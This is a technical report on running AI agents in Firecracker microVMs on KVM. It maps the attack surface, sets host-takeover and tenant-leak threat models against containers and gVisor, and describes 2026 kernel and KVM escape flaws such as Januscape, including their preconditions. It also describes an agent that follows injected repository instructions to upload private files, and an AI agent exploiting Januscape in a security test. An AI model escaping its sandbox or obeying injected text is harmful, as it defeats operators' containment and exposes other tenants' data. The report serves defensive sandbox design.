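# Firecracker microVMs and KVM: what can still be attacked when AI agents run in virtual machines

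## What happens when an agent's code runs in a microVM?

Firecracker is an open-source program that creates and runs small virtual machines on Linux. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on shared servers, and released the code in December 2018. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system, memory and disks, but shares the server's hardware with everything else running there. The physical machine and its operating system are called the host, and the virtual machine and its operating system are called the guest.

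Companies that rent out machines for AI agents have since adopted Firecracker. An AI agent is a language model plus the software that carries out its decisions by running commands, editing files and calling other services. E2B gives every agent session its own Firecracker virtual machine, and Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes* describes the same arrangement for Vercel Sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source system that does this on a single host. All of these are sandboxes, environments that confine a program so that any damage it does stays inside.

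Agents need confining because they run code that nobody has reviewed. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) mentions shell commands written by a model, third-party scripts that the agent fetches as it works, and plugins of unknown origin. Even routinely installing a software package can run scripts that came with it. The typical jobs Ghosh describes seem small, such as fixing a failing test or upgrading a dependency. But the agent needs a network connection to fetch packages and call its model, credentials such as an API key, and a way to hand back changed files. Each of these is also a way to leak data or alter something without approval. This can happen even if the model isn't malicious, because much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. A web page or a bug report can contain instructions that the model then follows, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

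### How KVM and Firecracker divide the work

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, files, devices and running processes. A server running virtual machines has one host kernel, and each virtual machine, or guest, has its own guest kernel. KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) is the part of the Linux host kernel that uses special processor features to run guests. It supplies virtual processors, memory and a few timers and interrupt controllers, but not disks or network cards. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary host program that sets up the virtual machine and supplies devices such as these.

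A microVM is a virtual machine that has few devices, starts quickly and is usually made for one workload. The "micro" refers to the virtual machine monitor (VMM). Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a vendor's article, points out that a 10 GB Ubuntu system counts as a microVM once Firecracker boots it, and that it has the same hardware boundary as any other KVM machine.

That boundary starts with the processor's guest mode, in which the guest's code runs directly on the physical processor and the guest kernel keeps its usual power over the guest's own programs. Certain events, such as a hardware interrupt or an attempt to use a device, cause a VM exit, in which the processor stops running guest code and hands control to KVM.

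Memory has its own mechanism, two-stage address translation. Programs on a modern computer do not use physical memory addresses. They use virtual ones, and the processor finds the real location in tables that the kernel maintains. For a guest, the processor does this twice:

- The guest kernel's tables turn a program's virtual address into a guest-physical address, which is a position in the memory that belongs to this guest.
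- A second set of tables, which KVM maintains, turns the guest-physical address into a location in the host's real memory.

An attacker who controls the guest kernel can rewrite the first set of tables but cannot access the second. If the guest uses an address that has no entry in the second set, the result is a VM exit instead of a memory access. Firecracker allocates the guest's memory inside its own process, so it can read and write all of it. The guest and Firecracker exchange disk and network requests through this shared memory.

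A microVM runs as a single host process, which an administrator can list or kill like any other (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020, *Firecracker*). Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* describes three types of thread inside that process, a thread being a strand of execution that the host kernel schedules separately. The API thread receives configuration commands, the VMM thread operates the virtual devices, and each virtual processor has its own thread. The host's ordinary scheduler decides when a virtual processor's thread runs on a physical processor. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation* advises programs to control a virtual processor from the thread that created it, for performance rather than security reasons.

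A virtual processor's thread runs in a loop. It calls KVM, which loads the guest's registers and switches the processor into guest mode, and the guest runs until the next VM exit. KVM handles most exits itself and resumes the guest. When an exit concerns a device that KVM does not supply, Firecracker handles it. Weissman, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2023) point out in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* that this design puts the code that serves the guest's devices in the same host process as the guest, though in another thread. Each guest on a machine has its own copy of that code.

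### One package installation, step by step

Suppose an agent repairing a web application is about to run "npm install", the usual command for fetching JavaScript packages, and no sandbox exists yet.

The request goes first to the control plane, the services that create, configure, connect and destroy sandboxes. In Lambda, according to Agache and colleagues, a placement service chooses a server, and a manager process on that server controls the Firecracker processes and keeps a few microVMs booted in reserve. Vercel says its own platform, code-named Hive, orchestrates clusters of microVMs across several regions. The control plane serves many customers, has authority over all their sandboxes, and runs entirely outside the agent's virtual machine.

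Next, the chosen host starts a Firecracker process. According to Firecracker's *Getting started*, the process needs read and write access to /dev/kvm, the file through which host programs use KVM. The operator's software then uses a local socket to give the process the locations of a guest kernel and a disk image (one file on the host that holds the guest's entire disk) and the name of a network interface, and finally tells it to start the guest. For simplicity, the guide leaves out the jailer, a companion program that in production confines the Firecracker process before any guest starts.

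A microVM can either boot from an image or resume from a snapshot, a saved copy of a microVM's memory and device state. According to E2B's *How it works*, the company prepares a snapshot by extracting a container's file system, installing the required software, starting a sandbox and saving it with its processes still running. Loading the snapshot later takes about 80 milliseconds. Vercel's documentation uses "snapshot" to mean a saved file system without the running processes.

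A small program inside the guest receives the command. In Lambda, this program is a "shim" that communicates with the host's manager process over an ordinary network connection. Agache and colleagues single out this protocol as important for security because it connects a control plane shared by all customers to a single customer's code. Tracekit Box sends commands over vsock, a direct channel between guest and host that needs no network. Ghosh treats even the receiving program as hostile, so the host limits the size of the messages it sends and parses them strictly.

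The guest kernel now starts npm as a process. When npm opens a file, allocates memory or launches another program, it makes a system call, a request to the kernel, which the guest kernel handles. Much of the installation work involves the host only in the loop of running the guest and handling its exits.

Writing to disk does involve Firecracker. When npm writes a line to its log, for example, the guest kernel keeps the change in memory for a while, then works out which blocks of its virtual disk must change. That disk is a virtio device, a simplified virtual device that the guest and VMM operate through shared memory. The guest's driver places a request in a queue there, giving the position on the disk, the length, and the data's address in guest memory. It then notifies the device by writing to a particular address. The second set of translation tables has no entry for that address, so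 the write causes a VM exit. KVM recognises the address and signals Firecracker's VMM thread, and the guest can carry on while that thread works.

Firecracker reads the request from shared memory, checks it, and writes to the disk image. The host kernel's file system and storage drivers handle this write as they would for any program. The host kernel does not need to interpret the guest's directories or file names, which are only data within one large file. When the write is done, Firecracker records the result in the queue and KVM delivers an interrupt to the guest.

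The packages are on a remote server, so the guest kernel builds a network packet to request them. Its driver queues the packet for the virtual network card, another virtio device, with the same kind of notification. Firecracker passes the data to a tap device, a network interface in the host kernel through which a VMM sends and receives a guest's packets. The host's networking code then routes the packet and applies any rules the operator has set.

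Those rules should include an egress filter, the host-side control that decides which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. The example in Firecracker's guide has none, and its rules forward the guest's traffic to the internet. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes Vercel's filter. The host redirects outbound TCP connections and name lookups to a firewall outside the microVM. When a domain rule applies to an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the server's name from the unencrypted opening message and checks it against the customer's list before connecting. Tracekit Box goes further and gives the microVM no network card, so there is no tap device and every connection must go over vsock to a proxy on the host.

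If the filter allows the connection, the reply comes back by the same route. npm unpacks the package and writes its files to the virtual disk in the same way as the log line. Any installation scripts run inside the guest.

### What the attacker controls

The usual threat model for such a sandbox assumes that the attacker controls the whole guest. Vercel (2026), announcing a bounty programme for sandbox escapes, assumes that the code is fully hostile and has root (the administrator's powers) and complete access to the guest kernel. Vercel already gives customers root so that they can install software. Ghosh assumes that the attacker controls every byte that leaves the guest. AWS took a similar position in 2018, describing customers' workloads as both "sacred" and "malicious" in *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*.

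*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents, states that a prompt injection and a dangerous error by the model call for the same defences, and that the design should treat the agent as fully privileged inside the sandbox in both cases.

If a design assumes that an attacker can take over the guest kernel, reaching that kernel no longer counts as a break. Vercel runs customers' code inside the microVM in a container, which is a process that the kernel confines using its own features. Vercel's bug bounty pays nothing for an escape from the container into the guest, because the company treats the microVM as the security boundary and the container as a convenience for developers. Controlling the guest kernel still helps an attacker, though. A normal program can reach the virtual disk only through the guest's driver, which writes well-formed requests. An attacker who controls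 the kernel can put any data in the request queue and change it while Firecracker is reading it.

So the npm command's route shows the attack surface, which is all the code and interfaces that an attacker's input can reach. It includes KVM's handling of VM exits, Firecracker's device code, the host kernel's file and network code, the egress filter, and the parts of the control plane that accept messages from the guest. The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break the isolation. It includes all of these and the processor, whose guest mode and translation tables everything else relies on, but not the guest kernel.

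### Four different harms

"Escape" is a loose word for what can go wrong, and four outcomes need separate treatment because they require different flaws.

Host takeover, the most serious outcome, results from a guest-to-host escape, in which code in a guest gains the power to read, change or run things on the host. A Lambda server runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs, and whoever controls its host kernel controls them all. The host may also hold secrets that operators deliberately keep out of the guest. Vercel's firewall, for instance, adds customers' credentials to outgoing requests on the host side. How much access the attacker gets at first depends on the flaw. A bug in KVM is a bug in the host kernel itself, while exploiting one in Firecracker gives the attacker control of a process that the jailer has already confined. The attacker doesn't need to find a new bug if the operator is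 slow to patch. A published one works just as well during the patch gap, which is the time between a flaw becoming discoverable and the fix running on a given host.

An attacker may instead want only to read another tenant's data. A tenant is a customer or task whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same host. Takeover would make this possible, but so might a leak through a shared processor, a snapshot that contains someone's password, or a control plane that connects a user to the wrong sandbox. Weissman and colleagues therefore use separate threat models for attacks on another user and attacks on the host. Vercel offered its highest reward, $50,000 per report, for reading or modifying another tenant's data.

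Crashing the host takes less skill than taking it over. A memory error that the attacker cannot control is of little use for takeover, but it may be enough to halt the host kernel, which stops every microVM on the machine. A crash confined to the agent's own guest is not a breach. In Firecracker, even a normal reboot from inside the guest ends the Firecracker process. Vercel's bounty also covered crashing a neighbour's sandbox, which is more serious than crashing one's own guest but less serious than crashing the host.

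An agent can make unauthorised network connections without exploiting a flaw in KVM or Firecracker. In Tuttle's example, an agent follows an instruction hidden in a code repository and uploads private files to an outside server while the microVM works as designed. Whether the connection is unauthorised depends on the sandbox's network policy. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, its sandboxes have unrestricted access to the public internet by default, so the upload would not violate the policy unless the customer had changed that setting.

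## What does virtualisation take away from an attacker?

Virtualisation mainly takes away an attacker's direct access to the host kernel. Code in a container has that access, which accounts for most of the security difference between containers and microVMs.

### Where a system call ends

The host kernel uses namespaces to give a container's processes a private view of files, other processes and network interfaces, and control groups to limit their share of memory and processor time. It also uses a filter called seccomp to reject system calls that the operator has not allowed. Every call that passes the filter runs in the host kernel, with arguments that the attacker chose.

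Linux has about 350 system calls. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift found in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) that Docker, the best-known container software, blocked only 44 of them by default. An operator can block more, but then programs start to fail. Agache and colleagues cite a count of 224 system calls for a typical Ubuntu installation and 15 for a trivial program, so a short list of allowed calls won't work for an agent that installs whatever its task needs. The first version of Lambda used containers to separate one customer's functions from each other, but gave each customer separate virtual machines.

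In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the same system call. It can offer its full set of features because the design already assumes that the attacker controls it. The host kernel handles the guest's VM exits and the system calls that Firecracker itself makes, which seccomp also limits.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, sits between the two. Its central part, the Sentry, is a kernel written in the Go language that runs as an ordinary host process. It intercepts a program's system calls and, in 2020, implemented 237 of them itself. To do so it had to make some calls to the host kernel, and its filter allowed 53. A separate process opens files on the Sentry's behalf, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still cannot open them directly. gVisor can use KVM to intercept calls, but it has no Linux guest kernel, and a program that needs an unsupported call won't run.

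Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured the difference on one server with current products, including E2B's self-hosted version, gVisor, and Daytona, which uses containers. They ran a trivial command a hundred times, then a Python job that loads two large data libraries, and recorded which host system calls each sandbox made. Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of call in both cases because the guest kernel handled the extra work. gVisor went from 33 kinds to 41, and the container from 57 to 62.

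They also looked for facts about the host that code in the sandbox could read, such as the processor model or disk serial numbers. Such facts help an attacker recognise a machine and guess which flaws it has. The container leaked host information in 10 of the 28 checks, gVisor in 2 and Firecracker in none.

In the comparison below, the 2020 figures come from Anjali and colleagues and the 2026 figures from Andronchik and Lokhmakov.

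| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles a program's system call | Host kernel | The Sentry, a host process | Guest kernel |
| Host system calls that the filter allows, 2020 | All but 44 of about 350 | 53 | 36 |
| Host system calls that the filter allows, 2026 | No filter (Daytona) | 84 | 55 |
| Kinds of host system call in the Python job, 2026 | 62 | 41 | 13 |
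| Host facts leaked, of 28 checks, 2026 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Daytona's software starts containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off the default filter, so a normal Docker installation would do somewhat better. The study also ranks the sandboxes by how many of 14 kernel features used in past exploits respond from inside them: 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B's microVM and 11 in Daytona's container. The responses in a microVM come mostly from the guest kernel, so E2B's higher count does not mean that the host is more exposed than under gVisor.

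### Firecracker's aims and figures

Agache and colleagues wanted the isolation of a virtual machine with overhead close to a container's, and set six requirements for the new Lambda. Functions on the same hardware had to be safe from each other. Thousands of them had to fit on one machine with little waste, run nearly as fast as on bare hardware, and start and stop quickly. Unmodified Linux programs had to work. AWS also had to be able to allocate more memory and processor time than the machine had, since most functions are idle most of the time. The team gave numerical targets for some of these requirements, but said that others, including isolation, "remain stubbornly qualitative".

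The results for the other five were good. A microVM started running application code in under 125 milliseconds, and one host could create up to 150 microVMs a second. Each microVM used about 3 MB of memory beyond what the guest received, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, a similar program, and 131 MB for QEMU, the large general-purpose VMM that people usually pair with KVM. In tests, AWS promised guests 20 times the available memory and processor time, and it used ratios of up to 10 in production. Performance was weakest on disk access, where a guest managed about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000.

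The paper's case for isolation rests on design choices, mostly decisions to leave things out. AWS stated the rule at the 2018 launch: "If it's not clearly required for our mission, we won't build it." QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker had only a network card, a disk, a serial port and enough of a keyboard controller to reset the machine. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines of code and the disk about 1,400. The guest gets a virtual disk instead of access to a host directory because file systems are large and complicated, and a disk exposes much less of the host kernel. AWS wrote Firecracker in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind past escapes.

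Firecracker has grown since the 2020 paper, from about 50,000 lines of code to 85,000, though it is still tiny compared with QEMU. The paper gives 24 allowed system calls (Anjali and colleagues counted 36 in a version from about the same time), and the filter now allows 55. Firecracker has also added PCI, a standard way of connecting devices, which the paper listed among the features it did without. One of Firecracker's two published vulnerabilities of 2026 was in the PCI code.

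### Four kernel flaws in 2026

In 2026 researchers published several flaws in the Linux kernel that let any local user become root. Operators ran kernels with these flaws both under containers and inside microVMs, so the cases are a fair natural test of how much protection the extra kernel adds.

Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia are closely related flaws that let an ordinary user alter the cached copy of a protected file, and from there become root. Linux keeps the contents of recently used files in memory, in the page cache, so that programs don't have to wait for the disk. The cache can hold files that ordinary users may read but only root may change. In all three flaws, the kernel processed encrypted data "in place", writing its output over the memory that held the input, even though that memory was part of the page cache.

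The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April 2026. The fault was in a module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions, and dated from a 2017 optimisation. Any user who could run code on a machine with that module could exploit it. Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*, explains that this was so bad for containers because they all share the host's page cache, so a change made in one container could affect another tenant's programs. The file on disk stayed intact, so examining the disk later would reveal nothing. The remedy was to update the kernel or, until then, disable the module.

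Hyunwoo Kim disclosed **Dirty Frag**, a pair of kernel flaws (CVE-2026-43284 and CVE-2026-43500), on 7 May. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-43284* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the kernel failed to mark some network packets as containing shared memory, and the code for ESP, a protocol for encrypted network traffic, then decrypted them in place. This flaw affected kernels from version 4.11 on and has been fixed in each maintained series, for example in 6.12.87 and 7.0.5. CVE-2026-43500 concerned RxRPC, a less common network protocol. Edera's *Dirty Frag*, an article from a company that sells isolation software, reports that a container with the default seccomp filter on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service could reach everything the attack required.

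**Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)** followed on 13 May, from William Bowling of the V12 security team. The kernel lost the same "shared" mark when it merged two network buffers. AlmaLinux (2026), which maintains a Linux distribution, warned that the flaw gave root on all major distributions and was the third of its kind in under two weeks. Operators who had disabled the ESP and RxRPC modules because of Dirty Frag were already protected, but others needed a new kernel.

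The **IPv6 fragmentation flaw** was an ordinary memory error. When assembling certain outgoing packets, the kernel miscalculated the space it needed and wrote past the end of a buffer. Massimiliano Oldani, who found the flaw in a Google bug-hunting programme, showed that an unprivileged user in a container could use it to get a root shell on the host. The published exploit needed user namespaces, which give an ordinary user administrator's powers within a private environment. AlmaLinux found that its version 10 was affected, but not versions 8 or 9, whose older kernels lack the faulty code. The fix appeared in the main kernel source before the flaw had a CVE number and before the stable kernels were fixed, so attackers could learn about the flaw from the patch.

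On a shared kernel, each of these flaws could turn one tenant's ordinary program into a threat to the whole server. Inside a microVM, the system calls that trigger them go to the guest kernel, so they change the guest's page cache or overflow the guest's packet buffer, both of which are in the guest's own memory. The attacker can't reach the second set of translation tables, however much of that memory they overwrite. This stays mostly true even if the host kernel has the same flaw. For instance, the IPv6 error occurs when the kernel builds a packet for a local program, but a guest's packets reach the tap device already built. Srnka points out that the attacker would also need a separate escape to get out of the microVM.

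The attacker does gain root in the guest, but providers such as Vercel grant that anyway. Gaining it matters only when an operator runs several tenants or tasks inside one microVM and relies on the guest kernel to keep them apart.

gVisor also did well here, for a different reason. According to Andronchik and Lokhmakov, flaws like Copy Fail mostly don't apply to it because the Sentry does not pass the necessary kinds of call to the host.

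### What the providers tested

The argument above is based on how the systems work, and the companies that promote it most strongly have a commercial interest in it. E2B's article came out one day after Copy Fail. It reports no test and ends with awkward questions for readers to ask providers that use containers. It does usefully add that E2B builds its guest kernels without the faulty module, so the attack would fail even inside the guest.

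declaw.ai, which sells Firecracker sandboxes for agents, did run a test. ShivamNayak11, in *Dirty Frag*, describes trying the public exploit for CVE-2026-43284 on deliberately unpatched kernels. In a Docker container with seccomp on, an unprivileged user became root in under two seconds. In a Firecracker microVM the exploit worked too, but only on the guest. The testers had started that guest with root and every privilege, so the microVM had the harder conditions. From inside it they could see no host processes or hardware, found no open ports on the host, and had only virtual disks.

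The result fits the theory, but it is weak evidence. The testers did little more than look around for a way to reach the host, and they did not attack KVM or Firecracker. The container results are also less conclusive than they seem. As root, the testers read a password file, the host kernel's boot parameters and some of Docker's storage paths. An unprivileged process in a container can usually see the last two anyway, and a container normally has its own password file. These reads are therefore better evidence of root access inside the container than of control over the host. The shared page cache is stronger evidence of host control, as is the exploit for the IPv6 flaw, which ended in a host root shell.

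### What lines of code measure

Nobody can measure isolation directly, so people often count lines of code instead. This is reasonable because any line in the trusted computing base may contain a flaw that breaks the isolation, and a shorter program is easier to review and test. Leaving out a device also removes all of its flaws, including those nobody has found. In 2020, Firecracker had 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU's 1.4 million.

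That comparison covers only the VMM. Both VMMs also need KVM, which has another 120,000 lines, more than Firecracker itself. Adding it to both sides cuts the advantage to about 89%. The count still omits the parts of the host kernel that Firecracker uses instead of writing its own: the scheduler, the memory manager, the storage and file-system code beneath the virtual disk, and the network code behind the tap device. The PwnEscape attack involved host kernel code of this sort, outside KVM. Agache and colleagues acknowledged that Firecracker "inherits a larger trusted compute base" in return for mature Linux components. The count also omits the software that starts and connects sandboxes.

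Anjali and colleagues measured how much of the host kernel runs under each kind of sandbox. They ran processor, network, memory and file benchmarks for ten minutes each and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines ran at least once. A plain Linux process used 63,163 lines, Firecracker 77,392, containers 90,595 and gVisor 91,161.

Even though a microVM has its own kernel, it made the host run more distinct kernel code than a program with no sandbox, and only about 15% less than a container. Part of the reason is KVM. In the processor benchmark, Firecracker used about 6,000 lines of KVM's code for Intel and AMD processors, while the container used almost none. In the network benchmark, Firecracker used about 12,400 lines of host networking code, compared with the container's 20,400.

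These numbers show that a microVM uses a substantial part of the host kernel, but the researchers warn that they are a poor guide to what an attacker can do with it. An attacker in a container can make about 300 kinds of system call, in any order and with bizarre arguments, and so reach code that a benchmark's ordinary requests would never run. An attacker in a microVM has to work through VM exits and through requests that Firecracker checks before acting on them. Firecracker also calls on the host far less often for some tasks. In the memory benchmark, the container triggered one of the host kernel's memory-mapping functions more than a million times, while Firecracker triggered it 3,741 times because the guest kernel managed its own memory.

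The kernel code that Firecracker uses may be safer than average. Agache and colleagues cite research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, and say that, in their experience, a VMM mostly uses such code. Copy Fail fits this pattern, since it was in an interface that few programs use.

Line counts also don't measure what an attacker would gain from a flaw. For a bug in Firecracker, that depends on the privileges the operator gives the Firecracker process. In the self-hosted E2B installation, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found Firecracker running as root with every Linux privilege, though its seccomp filter was still active.

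Counting known vulnerabilities has similar problems. In the two years to 20 May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 4 in runc (the program that starts Docker's containers), 3 in gVisor and 2 in Firecracker. The gap favours sandboxes that keep attackers away from most of the kernel. But many of the 3,500 would be useless for escaping a sandbox, and a project that looks harder for flaws will publish more of them. Firecracker also runs on the Linux kernel, so part of the kernel's total counts against it too.

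*Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* (Williams, Koller and Lum, 2018) argued that moving parts of the kernel, such as the network code, into ordinary processes can narrow the path to the host without a virtual machine. gVisor's record in 2026 gives that view some support, although the benchmark figures show that moving functions out of the kernel doesn't always stop the kernel's own versions from running. For agents, a microVM has the practical advantage of narrowing the path while still giving whatever the agent installs a complete Linux kernel.

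KVM remains the hardest part of the attack surface to dismiss. Edera, whose product competes with Firecracker, correctly objects that Firecracker shrinks the VMM but leaves the KVM interface unchanged. Andronchik and Lokhmakov write that an attacker can use a host kernel flaw to escape a microVM only if the VMM also has a flaw. This is true of Copy Fail and related flaws, but not of flaws in KVM, which a guest can reach without going through Firecracker.

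## How can KVM itself fail?

The jailer can't contain an attacker who exploits a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host kernel that the jailer relies on to confine the Firecracker process. Hyunwoo Kim, who disclosed Dirty Frag, published three escapes through KVM in the summer of 2026.

### What KVM does with a guest's input

KVM's most basic job is handling VM exits. A guest can cause one by checking which features the processor has or by writing to certain control registers. KVM then reads the guest's registers to determine the request. An attacker who controls the guest kernel chooses their contents. If KVM used one of these values as an array index without checking it, the host kernel would read or write the wrong memory. Every guest can reach this code, whichever VMM started it.

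Some exits also require KVM to emulate an instruction. When a guest accesses a device's address on an Intel or AMD machine, KVM may have to fetch the instruction from guest memory, decode it and carry it out in software. An attacker in the guest writes those instructions and can change them from a second virtual processor while KVM is reading them. Firecracker guests can trigger this emulation by accessing their virtual devices.

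OSV's *CVE-2021-4093* (2022), a vulnerability database entry, describes a flaw in how KVM handled repeated input and output instructions from guests that used SEV-ES, an AMD feature that encrypts a guest's registers. A malicious guest could make the host kernel read and write outside a buffer, which would crash the host and might let the guest escape. A normal Firecracker guest doesn't use SEV-ES, so it could not reach this flaw.

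KVM also maintains the second set of translation tables. It usually adds an entry when the guest first touches a page of its memory, and it must remove the entry when the host takes the page back. If an old entry survived, the guest could read or overwrite whatever the host put there next. Every Firecracker guest uses these tables. On a modern processor, the hardware combines them with the guest's own tables, so KVM doesn't need to read the guest's. Intel calls this feature EPT and AMD calls it NPT. Without it, KVM has to use shadow paging, an older method in which it reads the guest's tables and builds a combined set in software. That code is much harder to get right because the guest can change its tables at any time.

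KVM emulates the interrupt controllers and timers in the host kernel for speed. The guest programs them by writing to their registers, and several virtual processors may do so at once. KVM must keep the devices' shared state consistent, and a mistake in the order of two operations can corrupt host kernel memory. Firecracker uses these emulated devices, so its guests can reach this code, but they can't reach every kind of controller that KVM can emulate.

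KVM's most complicated job is nested virtualisation, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines. The Linux kernel documentation's *Running nested guests with KVM* calls the physical host L0, its guest L1 and the guest's guest L2. L1 needs the processor's virtualisation features (VMX on Intel, SVM on AMD), which KVM has to emulate because it can't give L1 direct access to them. To do this, KVM takes a block of settings that L1 has written for L2, checks it, and merges it with its own settings.

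Nesting also adds a third layer of address translation. The hardware handles only two, so KVM merges L1's second-stage tables with its own, which means it uses shadow paging again even on a processor with EPT or NPT. A guest can reach this code only if KVM allows nesting and the VMM offers the guest VMX or SVM.

### CVE-2021-29657, a check on data that could still change

Wilhelm (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, described an escape through KVM's nested virtualization code for AMD processors. To Wilhelm's knowledge, this was the first public account of a KVM escape that didn't also need a bug in a program such as QEMU.

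L1 keeps the block of settings for a nested guest in its own memory. KVM read this block twice, first to check it and then to use it, and another of L1's virtual processors could change it in between. Mend's *CVE-2021-29657* (2021) classes the result as a use-after-free, meaning the kernel kept using memory it had already released. The guest could then bypass the controls on the host's model-specific registers, which determine how the processor behaves. Wilhelm developed this into a full escape.

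To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed control of the guest kernel on an AMD host with nesting enabled. The flaw affected kernels from 5.10 until it was fixed in late March 2021, and the 5.11 series received the fix in version 5.11.12. KVM now copies the settings into its own memory before checking them, so the guest can't change what KVM has checked. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-29657* advised anyone who couldn't update to turn nesting off.

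Wilhelm thought that most deployments had escaped the problem, since the flaw had been exploitable for only about five months and large operators tend to run older kernels. But distributors often copy newer code into old kernels, so a version number isn't conclusive. Red Hat listed the real-time kernel of Enterprise Linux 8 as affected, even though it is nominally based on kernel 4.18.

Two more flaws in the same AMD code became public later that year. Red Hat's *CVE-2021-3656* and *CVE-2021-3653* describe a simpler cause. In each, KVM failed to validate one field in the settings, which could let L2 read and write the host's physical memory. A guest without SVM could not exploit any of the three flaws.

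### Januscape

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a flaw in KVM's shadow paging on Intel and AMD processors. It affected every kernel release from 2.6.36 in 2010 until the fix, according to the kernel's own record (MITRE, *CVE-2026-53359*, 2026).

KVM builds its combined tables out of shadow pages. For each page, it stores a guest frame number (a position in the guest's memory) and a "role" (the kind of table the page holds). A guest can map 2 MB of memory as a single block or as a table of separate 4 KB pages, and the two need shadow pages with different roles. If L1 switched from the block to a table at the same position, KVM should have created a new shadow page, but its code compared only the frame numbers, found a match and reused the old page.

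The memory error came later, during cleanup. KVM keeps a reverse map, a list of the shadow entries that point to each page of guest memory, so that it can find and delete them. Because the role was wrong, KVM recorded an entry under one frame number and then looked for it under another. It freed the shadow page but left the reverse-map entry pointing into it. When KVM next followed that pointer, it used memory that might by then hold something else.

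The calculation that produced the wrong number dates from a 2010 change that saved memory by not storing frame numbers for continuous blocks. According to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the fix makes KVM compare both the role and the frame number before it reuses a page.

An attacker needed control of a guest kernel on a host that either offered nested virtualization to that guest or used shadow paging for ordinary guests. Hosts rarely use shadow paging for ordinary guests, because they do so only if the processor lacks EPT or NPT or the operator has switched it off. Kim (2026) reported in *Januscape* that actions inside the guest alone could trigger the flaw, and published code that crashes the host. The flaw's severity is listed as 8.8 out of 10 in the kernel record. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known attacks at the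 time, but an AI agent has since used Januscape in a test by the security company Trail of Bits.

Januscape was left over from a flaw that the kernel's developers had just fixed. Red Hat's *Bug 2482587 (CVE-2026-46113)* (2026), opened in May, describes that earlier flaw, a mismatch in frame numbers that also arose after changes to the guest's tables. The fix didn't address the mismatch in roles, so anyone who studied the patch closely could have asked the same question that Kim did.

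Operators had little time to patch, because the fixed stable kernels came out on 4 July 2026 and the public record explained the cause the same day. Kim's announcement followed on 6 July. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that Talos Linux, the operating system beneath Cozystack's cloud platform, had no image with a fixed kernel yet. Cengiz Can (2026), of Ubuntu's publisher Canonical, posted Ubuntu's version of the patch on 10 July, which added six lines and removed four. The fix also went into kernel 5.15.222, but a mailing-list message from Senozhatsky (2026) shows that developers were still discussing how to adapt the repairs to the 5.15 series on 23 July.

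### Could a Firecracker guest use Januscape?

The flaw was in nearly every Linux release for 16 years, so many Firecracker hosts must have run a vulnerable kernel. Whether a guest could exploit the flaw depended on the host's settings, most of all whether the guest had VMX or SVM.

Operators generally say that Firecracker does not offer nested virtualization to its guests. iximiuz Labs' *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)* tells users of its training machines that Firecracker does not expose the necessary features, which keeps the attack surface small. A reply in *Nested virtualization on Fly.io*, a thread on the forum of a hosting company that also uses Firecracker, says the company decided against nesting because of the security implications.

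But Firecracker doesn't guarantee this in every configuration. Its CPU templates are optional lists of processor features to hide from the guest. According to the release notes, version 0.25.2 fixed two templates, T2 and C3, that had not been hiding VMX on hosts with newer kernels. Without a template, Firecracker largely passes on the features KVM offers, and KVM has allowed nesting by default since Linux 4.20.

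Nesting can work in a commercial product. Ellis's *Blazing fast CI with MicroVMs* describes how Actuated runs software build jobs in Firecracker microVMs, and Actuated's *Example* shows a customer starting a second Firecracker microVM inside the first. The operator has to enable nesting on a physical host and choose a guest kernel that includes KVM. Only the first step matters for security, because an attacker who controls a guest kernel without KVM can supply their own code in its place. Leaving KVM out only stops honest users from running virtual machines.

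So on a host that used EPT or NPT, a Firecracker guest could not reach Januscape if nesting was off or a template hid VMX or SVM. A host with Linux's defaults and no template may well have been exposed.

The answer is different when a company rents virtual machines from a cloud provider and runs Firecracker in them. The rented machine is then L1 and the agent's microVM is L2. Firecracker can run there only if the provider offers nesting. An agent would first have to take over the rented machine's kernel, and could then use Januscape against the provider's host.

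### Other KVM flaws of 2026

Amazon engineers Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul found another use-after-free in shadow paging by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of generated input until something breaks). Roy (2026) announced it on 30 March in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*. Any Intel or AMD guest could use it to corrupt host kernel memory if the guest had nested virtualization or the host had switched off EPT or NPT.

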